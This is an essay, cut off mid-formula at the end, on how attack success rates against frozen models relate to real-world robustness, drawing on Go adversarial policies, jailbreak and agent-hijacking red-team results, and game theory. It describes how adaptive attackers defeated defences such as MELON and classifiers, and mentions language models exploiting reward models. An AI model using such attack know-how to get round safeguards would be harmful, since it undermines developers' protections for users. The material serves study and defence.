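# What attack success against a frozen model says about adaptive robustness

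## What it means to attack a frozen model

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning system's ability to keep working properly while someone tries to make it fail. For example, a Go program might lose from a winning position, an image classifier might mistake a dog for an airplane, or a chatbot might give instructions its developer trained it to withhold. To measure robustness, researchers attack the system and count how often they succeed. When they do this to find weaknesses before a real attacker does, they call it red teaming.

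Most such tests target a frozen model, one whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and operating rules stay the same while an attacker studies and attacks it. Developers train the model, fix its weights and put it into service. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) attributes this practice to reliability, because engineers can test a finished model thoroughly but cannot yet verify in advance that a training process left running will keep producing good updates. Commercial language models follow the same pattern. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a given model name never change, and an updated version ships under a new name.

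A model that never changes gives an attacker a large advantage. Goodfellow imagined an image classifier that mislabels 2% of ordinary pictures, and an attacker who may submit 10,000 of them. The attacker sends ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes 50 tries on average, and then sends that picture 9,950 more times. The error rate rises from 2% to 99.51%, although the attacker needed no skill and the classifier recognises pictures exactly as well as before. Goodfellow concluded that deployed models would eventually have to become moving targets. A more cautious lesson is that the 99.51% figure is correct, but it takes some care to say what it measures.

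### From a game to an optimisation problem

When the players in a game are both making decisions, neither has a fixed problem to solve, because the value of a move depends on the opponent's reply, and that reply depends on what the opponent has come to expect. If one player instead commits to a fixed strategy, choosing each move in each position with a set probability, that player's replies become part of the other's environment, like dice rolls, and only one decision-maker is left.

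The algebra is short. Write π(b | s) for the probability that the frozen player chooses move b in position s, and T(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability that the game goes on to position s′ when the attacker plays a and the frozen player plays b. What the attacker faces is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

The sum runs over all the frozen player's moves, so b disappears from the left-hand side. The attacker has positions, actions, and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. Adding a reward makes this a Markov decision process, the standard problem of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, presents the reduction as exact, meaning that the optimal policy in this one-player problem is a best response to the frozen opponent. Garrido-Merchán also notes that the premise of a fixed opponent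 fails whenever both sides learn at once. If π changes from one game to the next, so does P, and the attacker is looking for a moving optimum with methods whose guarantees assume a stationary one.

A fixed opponent can still be hard to beat. The reduction above assumes a player who looks only at the current position. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) proves that when the fixed strategy depends on the whole history of play, finding the best response can be as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem long believed to have no fast solution. Freezing the defender therefore gives the attacker a definite target, but finding it may take more computation than the attacker has.

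### Game value, best response and exploitability

The definitions come from two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The game value, v\*, is the average payoff that a player can secure by perfect play, whatever the opponent does. The best response to a strategy π, written BR(π), is the strategy that does as well as possible against π in particular. It may do badly against everyone else. Exploitability is the distance between the two:

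exploitability(π) = v\* − v(π, BR(π)),

where v(π, BR(π)) is what π earns against its best response. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use the same gap but keep the word "exploitability" for its average over both players. For a single strategy the gap itself is the simpler measure.

Rock-paper-scissors is a small example of this. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The game is symmetrical, so its value is 0, and a player can guarantee that value by choosing each move a third of the time. If a defender instead plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an attacker who always plays paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors averages −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, the defender's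 payoff against it is −0.25, and the defender's exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25.

The attacker gains that quarter of a point per round, on average, as long as the defender stays frozen. If the defender switches to scissors, always playing paper loses every round, and each loss cancels the average gain from four earlier rounds. The original measurement was correct, but it applied to a mix of moves the defender no longer plays.

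But the switch protects the defender only against the known attack and leaves it more vulnerable to the best one. Always playing scissors has an exploitability of 1, four times that of the old mix, because an attacker who notices the change and turns to rock will win every round. Noticing a weakness takes time, though. An attacker who did not know the original mix would need to play about 44 rounds of paper before the expected winnings were two standard deviations above zero, so how often the defender changes strategy matters as well as what it changes to.

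Exploitability doesn't measure how hard it is to find the best response to a program. Timbers and colleagues illustrate this with chess. A strong program that loses to a single ingenious line of play is as exploitable as one that resigns every game, because both lose every game against their best response. For this reason, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) includes among its measures of robustness the amount of computation an attacker needs for training before it wins reliably.

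In large games nobody can calculate the best response exactly, so researchers approximate it by search or by training an opponent. An opponent trained to beat one particular victim, with no need to play well in general, is called an adversarial policy. Its success against the victim gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) notes this about its own adversarial policy, which won over 97% of games against a fixed copy of a superhuman Go program. That program had learned by self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. Idealised versions of self-play provably arrive at a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but practical versions have no such guarantee.

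### Who adapts, and when

The attacker and the defender may each adapt to the other or not, which gives four cases. A static attack is prepared in advance and not changed, while an adaptive attacker changes method after seeing what the particular defence does. An adaptive defender changes the model, or the safeguards around it, in response to attacks.

| | Frozen defender | Adaptive defender |
|---|---|---|
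| **Static attack** | A stored set of attack prompts run against one version of a model | Last month's attacks tried on a service that has since been updated against them |
| **Adaptive attacker** | Most serious red-team tests; a deployed service between updates | A deployed service over months, with attackers and developers answering each other |

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) report figures for all four in *Self-Evolving Defense*. They protected an AI agent built on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash with either Llama Guard 3, a fixed classifier that screens requests, or their own defence, which turns each successful attack into a written rule for use in later conversations. The model's weights stay fixed in both setups, but in the second the system as a whole learns. Against stored attack prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the fixed classifier let 8.2%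 through and the learning defence 3.1%. Two automated attackers that rewrite their prompts after each response succeeded 97.9% and 39.9% of the time against the fixed classifier, and 17.8% and 7.8% against the learning defence.

The move from static to adaptive attacks changed the results far more than one would expect from the first pair of numbers. Comparing the two defences doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because they also differ in design. A separate run by Le and colleagues does isolate it. One adaptive attacker, aimed at a different model (GLM-5.2), succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% when the researchers froze the rule library after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when they let it grow. Most of the protection in that run came from rules the system already had, and continued learning added a smaller amount.

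Published tests of new defences often belong in the top left of the table. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, complain that researchers commonly reuse fixed sets of old attack prompts, or run generic attack programs without adapting them to the defence. A proper red-team exercise usually belongs one row lower, because people or programs revise their attacks after failures while the model stays fixed. In some exercises the model changes too. For example, OpenAI describes tests of its biosecurity safeguards in which the UK's AI Security Institute probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the probing resumed.

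A deployed service moves between cells of the table over time. Between updates, anyone who can query it is an adaptive attacker facing fixed weights, which is the situation the red team simulated. Even then the freeze may be partial. Anthropic warns customers that the safety classifiers and other machinery around a model can change while the weights do not. In December 2025, after an internal attack program discovered a new class of attacks, OpenAI shipped a retrained model and stronger safeguards to all users of the agent in its Atlas browser, which reads web pages and clicks on a user's behalf. OpenAI wants to run this cycle of discovery and repair continuously, according to its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). On the day of such an update, an attack tuned to the old version becomes a static attack on a changed defender. It stays static only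 until the attacker starts experimenting again, as OpenAI expects adversaries to do.

### Counting successes

Tests of language models usually report an attack success rate rather than exploitability. This rate is the share of attempts that succeed, or of targets successfully attacked, under stated conditions. The choice between the two matters a good deal. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026), a paper on OpenAI's automated attacker, reports the share of test cases in which at least one attack works and plots it against the number of queries the attacker may send. That number is the attempt budget, which other tests may set as a limit on tries or computation.

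If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of working, the success rate per attempt is 5%, but the expected share of targets broken after 50 attempts at each is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts are not independent, and extra ones often add less than this calculation suggests. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of AI agents connected to business software, gave attackers five attempts per scenario. Of the attacks that eventually succeeded, 64.8% did so on the first attempt and 82.0% by the second. Even so, NIST, the US standards agency, advises that repeated attempts may give a more realistic picture than single ones. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of success rates are between things too different to compare.

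Attack success rate is loosely related to exploitability. If a perfect defence would block every attack, then the success rate of the strongest possible attacker measures how far the defender falls short of perfect, as the exploitability formula does in games. No test includes that attacker, so the rate a red team reports is only what one attacker achieved, with one budget, against one version of the model.

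### Too high or too low?

If a red team breaks a frozen model in 90% of cases, that figure could overstate or understate how often attacks will succeed against a service built on the model.

Attack success against a frozen model may overstate the vulnerability. The red team practised on a target that could not react, and its best attack may stop working once the developer retrains the model or adds a filter. The test may also have left out protections that the real service has. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that one of their evaluations inflates success rates for this reason. A red team also usually faces no penalty for failed attempts. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder who hopes to fool a face-recognition camera with patterned glasses. If the only way to test a pair is to walk up to a guarded door, the intruder may not get a second try.

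The red team's success rate may also understate the vulnerability, because a better-funded or more patient attacker could find what the team missed. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and got past the majority of them more than 90% of the time. Once one person finds a working attack, many others can copy it before the developer fixes the flaw. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, says OpenAI has an advantage here because a central service can watch all its users for signs of a new attack and block it for everyone, but this doesn't protect the users whom the attack reaches first. A 90% success rate can therefore overstate next month's losses while still understating what a determined attacker could do today.

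## The view that breaking a fixed model shows a real vulnerability

Many researchers who build attacks hold that a successful attack exposes a real weakness, even if the defender had no chance to respond. They base this view on how developers deploy models and on what security engineers have long assumed about attackers, and they don't claim that defenders never adapt.

### The fixed victim as the ordinary case

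In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries to beat simulated humanoid robots at games such as a penalty shootout, keeping each victim fixed during training. They justified this as "the common case of a pre-trained model deployed with static weights", and added that freezing a validated model is standard practice in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. Wang and colleagues relied on the same premise when they attacked a Go program, and pointed out that anyone who can run a copy of a commercial or open-source program has a fixed victim to practise on. That copy stays fixed even if the developer later updates the original.

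Testing also prolongs a freeze. According to *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), developers in safety-critical fields must fully re-evaluate an updated model to satisfy regulators or internal auditors, which delays updates. The paper proposes a way to guarantee in advance that an update will preserve a given level of performance. Until developers can rely on such a method, each version stays in service longer and attackers have more time to study it.

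*Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement learning systems should keep learning. It disputes that freezing them is safer, because conditions change and a fixed policy then either gets worse or needs people to step in, both of which carry risks. This objection would have little point if freezing models were rare.

### An attacker who knows the design

Security engineers judge a system against an attacker who already knows how it works. This is Kerckhoffs's principle. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has everything except the key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They allow the defender a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. New random numbers for each input qualify,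 as long as the attacker knows their distribution. An attacker could recover a fixed random vector added to every output by subtracting the expected output from the observed one, so that vector does not qualify.

Nasr and colleagues hold language model defences to the same standard. One of their targets, MELON, runs an AI agent a second time with a hidden dummy request in place of the user's, and treats any action that appears in both runs as a sign of attack. An automated attack with no knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time and one with full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time, so keeping the defence secret would have helped a little until attackers learned how it worked.

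This view also assumes an attacker with ample resources. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who takes as long as necessary to find the best attack. Nasr and colleagues accept defences that rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but not a defence that can be broken in 24 hours on a cluster of ordinary GPUs. They say they want to know whether a defence works, and leave aside how hard it is to break.

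Some well-known attacks needed less knowledge of the victim than Kerckhoffs's principle assumes an attacker has. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries saw only how the victim acted. Wang and colleagues could run the victim's neural network on any input, but could not see its weights.

### Any attack found is a lower bound

No test can try every attack, but each successful one puts a floor under what the best attacker could do. Write s(π, a) for the success rate of attack a against model π. For any attack a that the rules allow,

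s(π, a) ≤ max_a′ s(π, a′),

where the maximum runs over all permitted attacks. If a red team's attack works in 90% of cases, then the best attacker succeeds at least 90% of the time against the same version under the same conditions, give or take sampling error. Adversarial policies bound exploitability from below for the same reason.

Failed attacks don't set an upper limit on how vulnerable a model is. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, while a test shows only that certain attacks didn't. They give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but an attacker who searches for one deliberately may find it. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A mathematical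 proof can set an upper limit, but Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs generally cover only a specific set of examples.

A lower bound can also be true but uninteresting. Nobody can compute optimal play in Go, so every Go program has weak spots, and a rival that had trained for longer would expose some of them by playing better. Wang and colleagues hesitate to call that an attack. They look for an adversary that beats the victim but loses to players the victim would beat, and they count the computation used to train it. Exploits that take little computation to find are surprising, because self-play should already have removed them. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries for less than 3% of the steps used to train the victims.

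### Why moving second helps

A developer who freezes a model has committed to a strategy, and the attacker chooses a reply. Let L(d, a) be the defender's expected loss when the defender uses d and the attacker uses a. Then

max_a min_d L(d, a) ≤ min_d max_a L(d, a).

On the left the attacker commits first and the defender replies. On the right the defender commits first. The inequality means that committing first never helps the defender and may hurt. To prove it, take any defence d′ and any attack a′. The best reply to a′ loses no more than d′ loses to a′, and d′ loses no more to a′ than to the attack that suits it worst:

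min_d L(d, a′) ≤ L(d′, a′) ≤ max_a L(d′, a).

Since this holds for every pair, it holds for the a′ that makes the left side largest and the d′ that makes the right side smallest.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with points on a line. Half the points are labeled "minus" and sit at 0. The other half are labeled "plus" and are split equally between −1 and 1. The defender can use either of two classifiers. The left classifier labels anything below −½ "plus", and the right classifier labels anything above ½ "plus". With no attacker, each gets a quarter of the points wrong.

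Now suppose an attacker can shift every point by up to 1. If the defender commits to the left classifier, the attacker moves the points at 0 to −1 and the points at −1 to 0. The classifier already misclassified the points at 1, so the error rate is 100%. If the attacker instead commits first, and moves the minus points to 1 and all the plus points to 0, the defender replies with the left classifier. It still gets the minus points right, and the error rate is 50%.

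Randomising removes this gap. If the defender tosses a fair coin to choose a classifier for each input, the attacker no longer knows which way to push the minus points and fools the defender on only half of them. Plus points moved to 0 still fool both classifiers, so the error rate is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 75%. An attacker who moves first can guarantee the same 75% by pushing the minus points left or right at random, so it no longer matters who moves first.

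John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two sides of the inequality are equal in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, provided both players may randomise. Meunier and colleagues prove a similar result for attacks on classifiers, although the defender may get arbitrarily close to the optimum without reaching it. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) shows that in its version of the game no pair of deterministic strategies is an equilibrium, so without randomising at least one side can always gain by switching strategy.

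Freezing a model need not put the defender at a disadvantage. A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move at random with equal probability can publish that policy and never change it, because the individual choices stay unpredictable. But a trained model is seldom like this player, because the theorems show only that a good enough mixture exists, and training still has to find it. Gleave and colleagues' victims had trained by self-play, and their losses to the new adversaries showed that they had not reached an equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues did build a mixture of image classifiers, which kept 55% accuracy under an adaptive attack, against 42% for ordinary adversarial training, but still failed on nearly half the images.

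Randomness can even help an attacker who can try repeatedly. In the coin-toss example, someone who submits the same shifted minus point five times will fool the defender at least once about 97% of the time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor". In the same paper, three published defences that rely on random noise turned out to get most of their protection from other components. When each had to reuse the same noise every time, two lost almost no robustness. The third, which cleans images with a diffusion model, fell from 88% accuracy under attack to 67%, but recovered fully when it rotated through three noise patterns.

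Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so repeating an attack makes success more likely against them too. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

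### One discovery, many attackers

In *Class Breaks*, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) uses the title term for a flaw that defeats a whole class of systems at once. He illustrates it with two kinds of door lock. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and has to be done again for each door. A design flaw in an electronic hotel lock may let one person make a card that opens every door, then publish software that lets people with no skill do the same. Schneier likens the risk to a flood, which hits everyone in town or no one, whereas burglary affects one house at a time.

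A frozen model can be open to a class break because many users share one set of weights. If an attack costs C to discover and each use brings a net gain of g, the attack pays for itself after C/g uses. At $50,000 to discover and $5 per use, that is 10,000 uses, which may be too many for one person but not for a large group sharing the method. Schneier expects attackers to keep exploiting a class break until someone fixes the flaw, so the total damage depends on how long the model stays unchanged.

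### Attacks made for the target

NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that evaluations have to keep evolving because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets and defences. In NIST's own hijacking experiments, the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024 resisted known attacks far better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them worked only 11% of the time. Red teamers from NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute then designed attacks for the new model, using one set of tasks to develop them and another to test them. The best of these attacks worked 81% of the time.

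Anyone who tested the upgraded model with only the old attacks would have thought it fairly safe. But if attackers must tailor their methods to each model, a success rate measured on one version does not show how vulnerable the next one is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on failed defences for image classifiers, therefore counts an attack as adaptive only if it accounts for the latest version of the defence.

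### From "can be broken" to "will be broken"

A successful attack on a fixed model conclusively refutes the claim that no attacker with the same access and budget can make that version fail under the same rules. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, observes that a single failure can show a system to be insecure, while no observation can show it to be secure. The refutation holds only if the attack stays within the rules of the claim. If a developer claims only that an image classifier withstands one kind of small change to a picture, Carlini and colleagues do not count success with a different kind as a break, though they consider it useful research.

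Predicting that someone will break the deployed system requires further assumptions. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, distinguishes what can happen from what will, and notes that people in computer security often equate the two because attacks cost almost nothing. He had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. A similar prediction about a language model requires an attacker who wants the result and has about as much access and as many attempts as the red team had. It also requires that the deployed system have no effective protection that was missing from the test, and that the attack happen before the vulnerability is fixed. The attacker's motive can be doubtful. Carlini and colleagues, for example, doubt that real adversaries have much financial reason to fool self-driving cars, a common example in the research literature.

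The prediction also needs a deadline, such as "someone will break this model within three months." Without one, it can never be proved wrong, because the break could still come later. If the prediction is about harm, it also needs to specify severity. NIST points out that an overall success rate gives the same weight to an agent sending a harmless email to a stranger as to one leaking a user's files.

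The lower bound applies only to the model that was attacked, and its successor could in principle have no weakness at all. Predicting that the successor will also be vulnerable requires evidence that repairs leave the old flaw in place or that new flaws are about as easy to find. Gleave and colleagues offer a small piece of such evidence from a game in which a robot tries to run past a blocker. They retrained the runner against an adversary that had been winning 87% of the time, and the adversary's win rate fell to about 10%. When they ran their attack method again on the retrained runner, the new adversary won at least as often as the first one originally had. The new adversary tripped the runner by lying on the ground, whereas the first had made the runner fall without touching it.

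The old attack stopped working after the repair, but a second adversary still beat the runner, so a forecast that the runner would stay beatable would have been correct. This was one round of repair in one simulated game, and Gleave and colleagues thought that repeated retraining might protect against a range of adversaries. Nasr and colleagues broke many language model defences, which supports the same kind of forecast. Both forecasts extrapolate from past failures, so they are reliable only if future defences resemble the ones that failed.

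## The view that attacking a frozen model overstates the danger

Critics who hold this view accept that a successful attack sets a lower bound on a frozen model's vulnerability. They dispute that the bound shows much about danger, because the test gives the attacker advantages that few attackers have elsewhere. Wang and colleagues' attack on the Go program KataGo drew this objection in early 2023. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the 2022 first version of their paper, had already described the opponent as a "frozen KataGo victim" and reported winning over 99% of games when KataGo played without search, or looking ahead. In January 2023 they reported winning over 77% against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and their final paper raised that to 97%. The higher win rate did not answer the objection, because KataGo still could not adapt to the attack.

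### Losing the same way twice

People who lose to a trick tend to remember it, and other players hear about it, but a frozen program keeps losing the same way until someone retrains it. Beating it 97% of the time is therefore like beating a player who forgets every game. A player with a normal memory might lose once or twice and then stop falling for the trick.

Shin Jinseo, the world's top Go player, adapted in this way during a three-game match against KataGo in July 2026. He played with a two-stone handicap, which gave him a lead of about 18 points. A strange early move by KataGo unsettled him in the first game, and he lost badly. According to a Chinese match report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he then gave up his rash approach and began the second game with the Flying Dagger, a long opening sequence that fills a corner and leaves less room for a comeback. He won that game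 by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

KataGo doesn't learn from the games it plays, so it carried nothing over from one game to the next. But three handicap games can't show how much Shin's memory helped him. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Nate Morse, a Go teacher interviewed by Lantz in *Go Lives*, says that KataGo played with some of its handicap settings turned down, which made it less aggressive.

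*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) similarly argues that attackers will struggle to evade detectors that use machine learning, especially "dynamic" ones, whose models change over time.

Memory does more to limit repeated losses than to prevent the first one. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p while a flaw is open, the defender notices after D attempts, and the repair then takes R days, with λ attempts arriving each day. The expected number of successful attacks is

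p(D + λR).

With p = 0.97, D = 10 and λ = 100, a one-day repair allows about 107 successful attacks, and a 60-day repair allows about 5,830. A test on a frozen model measures only p. The memory argument is right that p alone doesn't determine the damage, but a defender who can adapt still needs to notice attacks and repair the flaw quickly.

An attack can be difficult to notice. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until a move or two before the adversary captures its stones, according to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a February 2023 post about the attack. The final score does reveal the loss, but outside games an attack may succeed without anyone knowing. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that attacks on machine learning systems are much more common than many practitioners realise.

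In the comments on the post *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, Adam Gleave, a co-author of the Go attack, and a commenter named Ryan discussed a victim that, unlike a frozen model, receives corrections. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that learns to score answers from people's judgments. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, much as the Go adversary exploits KataGo. Ryan argued that new human judgments fix each exploit in turn, so the weakness mainly increases the amount of human data developers need. Gleave mostly agreed about this simple case, but added that the process fails when answers are too complex for people to judge, because nobody can supply the correction.

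Repairs also take time. KataGo's weakness involved large rings of connected stones, which its creator, David Wu, thought probably occurred naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so ordinary self-play had taught the program little about them. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu said the project had begun to start a few tenths of a percent of its training games from positions with such rings. After two months, KataGo's evaluations of many of these positions had changed greatly, but it was still improving with each new network. A repair may also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness survived adversarial training.

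People don't always learn as quickly as the memory argument assumes. The Flying Dagger, the opening Shin used, was once a known weakness of Go programs. A member of Wang and colleagues' team wrote in the same discussion that developers had since built targeted countermeasures, so nobody could use it to beat top programs consistently. But according to Morse, human players still fall for tricks in this opening after years of study.

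### Practising on a perfect copy

No human player faces an opponent who has prepared as Wang and colleagues' adversary did. It could play as many games as it needed against a faithful copy of its victim, KataGo, and it used KataGo's own network to predict replies while planning its moves. Its training took up to 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, or roughly 2,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor.

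In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the post's author compared the attack to preparing for a game against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and argued that a win counts the same whether the winning idea came from a computer, a friend or a book. A commenter replied by imagining a simulator of Carlsen that an opponent could query millions of times, and doubted that the opponent would deserve the credit for beating Carlsen with a trick found this way.

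For security, whether the attacker could have succeeded without the copy matters more than who deserves the credit. The evidence suggests that the copy helped a great deal. Tony Wang, a novice at Go, comfortably beat the adversary that had beaten KataGo. The research team's page *Human games* notes that this comparison was imperfect, because the adversary had learned to play against KataGo and, with no accurate model of Wang, predicted his moves as if he were KataGo.

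This also weakens the comparison with people. Nobody can play a Go champion millions of times and erase the champion's memory after each game, so we don't know whether such a search would find a comparable blind spot. This lack of access may partly explain why no tricks of this kind are known to work against human experts.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the weights private and limit how many queries each user sends. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* examines attacks on image classifiers that use only the model's answers. Earlier papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the methods worked less well against real cloud services, which the paper attributes to common mistakes in the earlier experiments. An attacker's practice attempts may also attract attention. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) found that this probing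 stands out from ordinary use.

Limits on access don't help if a copy is already public. KataGo is open source, and its developers have released its entire training history, which let Wang and colleagues train their adversary against successively stronger versions. Shin used this openness too. According to Morse, he had memorised KataGo's answers to the opening he played in the second game.

An attacker also needs less access to use a method than to discover it. After Wang and colleagues found their attack, strong human players learned it and beat several top programs without a computer's help during play. A provider who prevents outsiders from practising may delay the first discovery, perhaps for a long time, but cannot remove people's knowledge of a working method once it has been found.

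### The network and the system around it

A neural network is usually one part of a larger system, and testing it alone may miss protections that the other parts provide. Wang and colleagues' first adversary, for example, tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search after only 20.4 GPU-days of training. KataGo's network alone plays about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players, but the program normally searches before it moves.

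When KataGo searched just eight positions per move, the same adversary's win rate fell to 15%. The adversary could raise this to 88% by simulating KataGo's search exactly, but that took much more computation. The team acknowledges on its website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that the attack stops working once the victim uses even a small amount of search. The 99.9% figure was therefore a badly misleading measure of KataGo's vulnerability in normal use.

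Wang and colleagues then blocked the passing trick with a fixed rule and trained a new adversary, which found the weakness involving rings of stones. It won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo playing without search. Search gave KataGo some protection, but the adversary still won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which they estimated made it much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 72%.

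In Go the complete program was available for testing, but online services are harder to reproduce. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, criticise research on attacks for neglecting how companies use machine learning. In a talk about the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues described Facebook's spam detection system, which has several layers and mixes machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries, and relatively few events reach the deep learning model at the bottom. The system's response also takes time and reflects several layers, so an attacker learns little about why an attempt failed.

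Suppose an attack fools the model 90% of the time but gets past one outer layer only 20% of the time and a second only 30%. If the model and the layers fail independently, the attack beats the whole system 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 5.4% of the time. But assuming independence favors the defender, because an attacker who understands the system can design an attempt to pass every layer.

The extra parts can also create new weaknesses. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), based on Microsoft's experience, reports that the most effective attacks often combine tactics against several weak points in a system. A test of the model alone might therefore give a success rate that is too low. Developers need to test the complete system to find out whether the rate is too low or too high.

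### Attackers who take the cheapest route

Researchers often construct attacks using gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would affect a model's output. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers usually have simpler methods available and choose whichever one achieves their goal with the least effort. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence of a real incident in which the attacker had used gradients.

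Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep learning system to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset that the researchers examined more closely, attackers had used simple tricks, some of them decades old, such as cropping or masking images and stretching company logos.

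Researchers commonly measure the resources an attack needs by counting queries, but this leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

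The cost argument can be put as a break-even calculation. Suppose an exploit costs C to find and u per successful use, while the cheapest other route costs k per success, with k greater than u. The exploit becomes cheaper after n successes, where

n > C / (k − u).

If C is $50,000, u is $1 and k is $3, finding the exploit pays off only after more than 25,000 successes. Most attackers would take the other route, however often the exploit works in a test. If the defender then closes that route and the next cheapest route costs $11 per success, the threshold falls to 5,000. The cost argument is therefore a good guide to what attackers do now, but it becomes weaker as other defences improve.

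Later work on network security agrees with Apruzzese and colleagues about present practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders can't see an intrusion detector's gradients and that operators don't design detectors to answer outsiders' queries. Simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are a more practical attack.

But attacks that take little effort can be dangerous too. Microsoft's red team found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. If a red team breaks a model by rewording requests, the argument about attackers' resources gives no reason to discount the result. That argument applies only to attacks that need extensive preparation, such as the one on KataGo, which used a great deal of computation but no gradients from the victim's network.

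Attackers can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes against a commercial detector and keeps whichever works best. This attacker needs only the detector's outputs. Apruzzese and colleagues were cautious about their own slogan. They ended their talk by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

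## The view that a success rate means little without its test conditions

People who hold the first two views disagree about what a high success rate implies, but both groups take the rate itself for granted. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that this is often a mistake. Researchers use success rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a new attack beats an old one, but many of these comparisons use numbers that measure different things or measure the right thing badly. The problem also affects any inference from a frozen model to a deployed one, because that inference compares the rate in the test with the rate in deployment.

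### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues begin with an analogy to a drug trial. Suppose the survival rate is 65% on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one, but the first rate is measured after two years and the second after three. These figures don't show which treatment is better. Enrolling more patients wouldn't help, because the two rates would still measure different things.

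An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of an underlying probability, α. To define α, testers have to decide which responses count as a success (a criterion s), which goals attackers are likely to have (a distribution D), and what access and resources the attacker gets. They also have to decide how to turn several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. If the attacker makes K attempts at goal P and receives responses R₁ to R_K, one common choice is to count the goal as achieved when any attempt works:

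α_K = Pr over P ~ D [ s(R_k; P) = 1 for at least one k ≤ K ].

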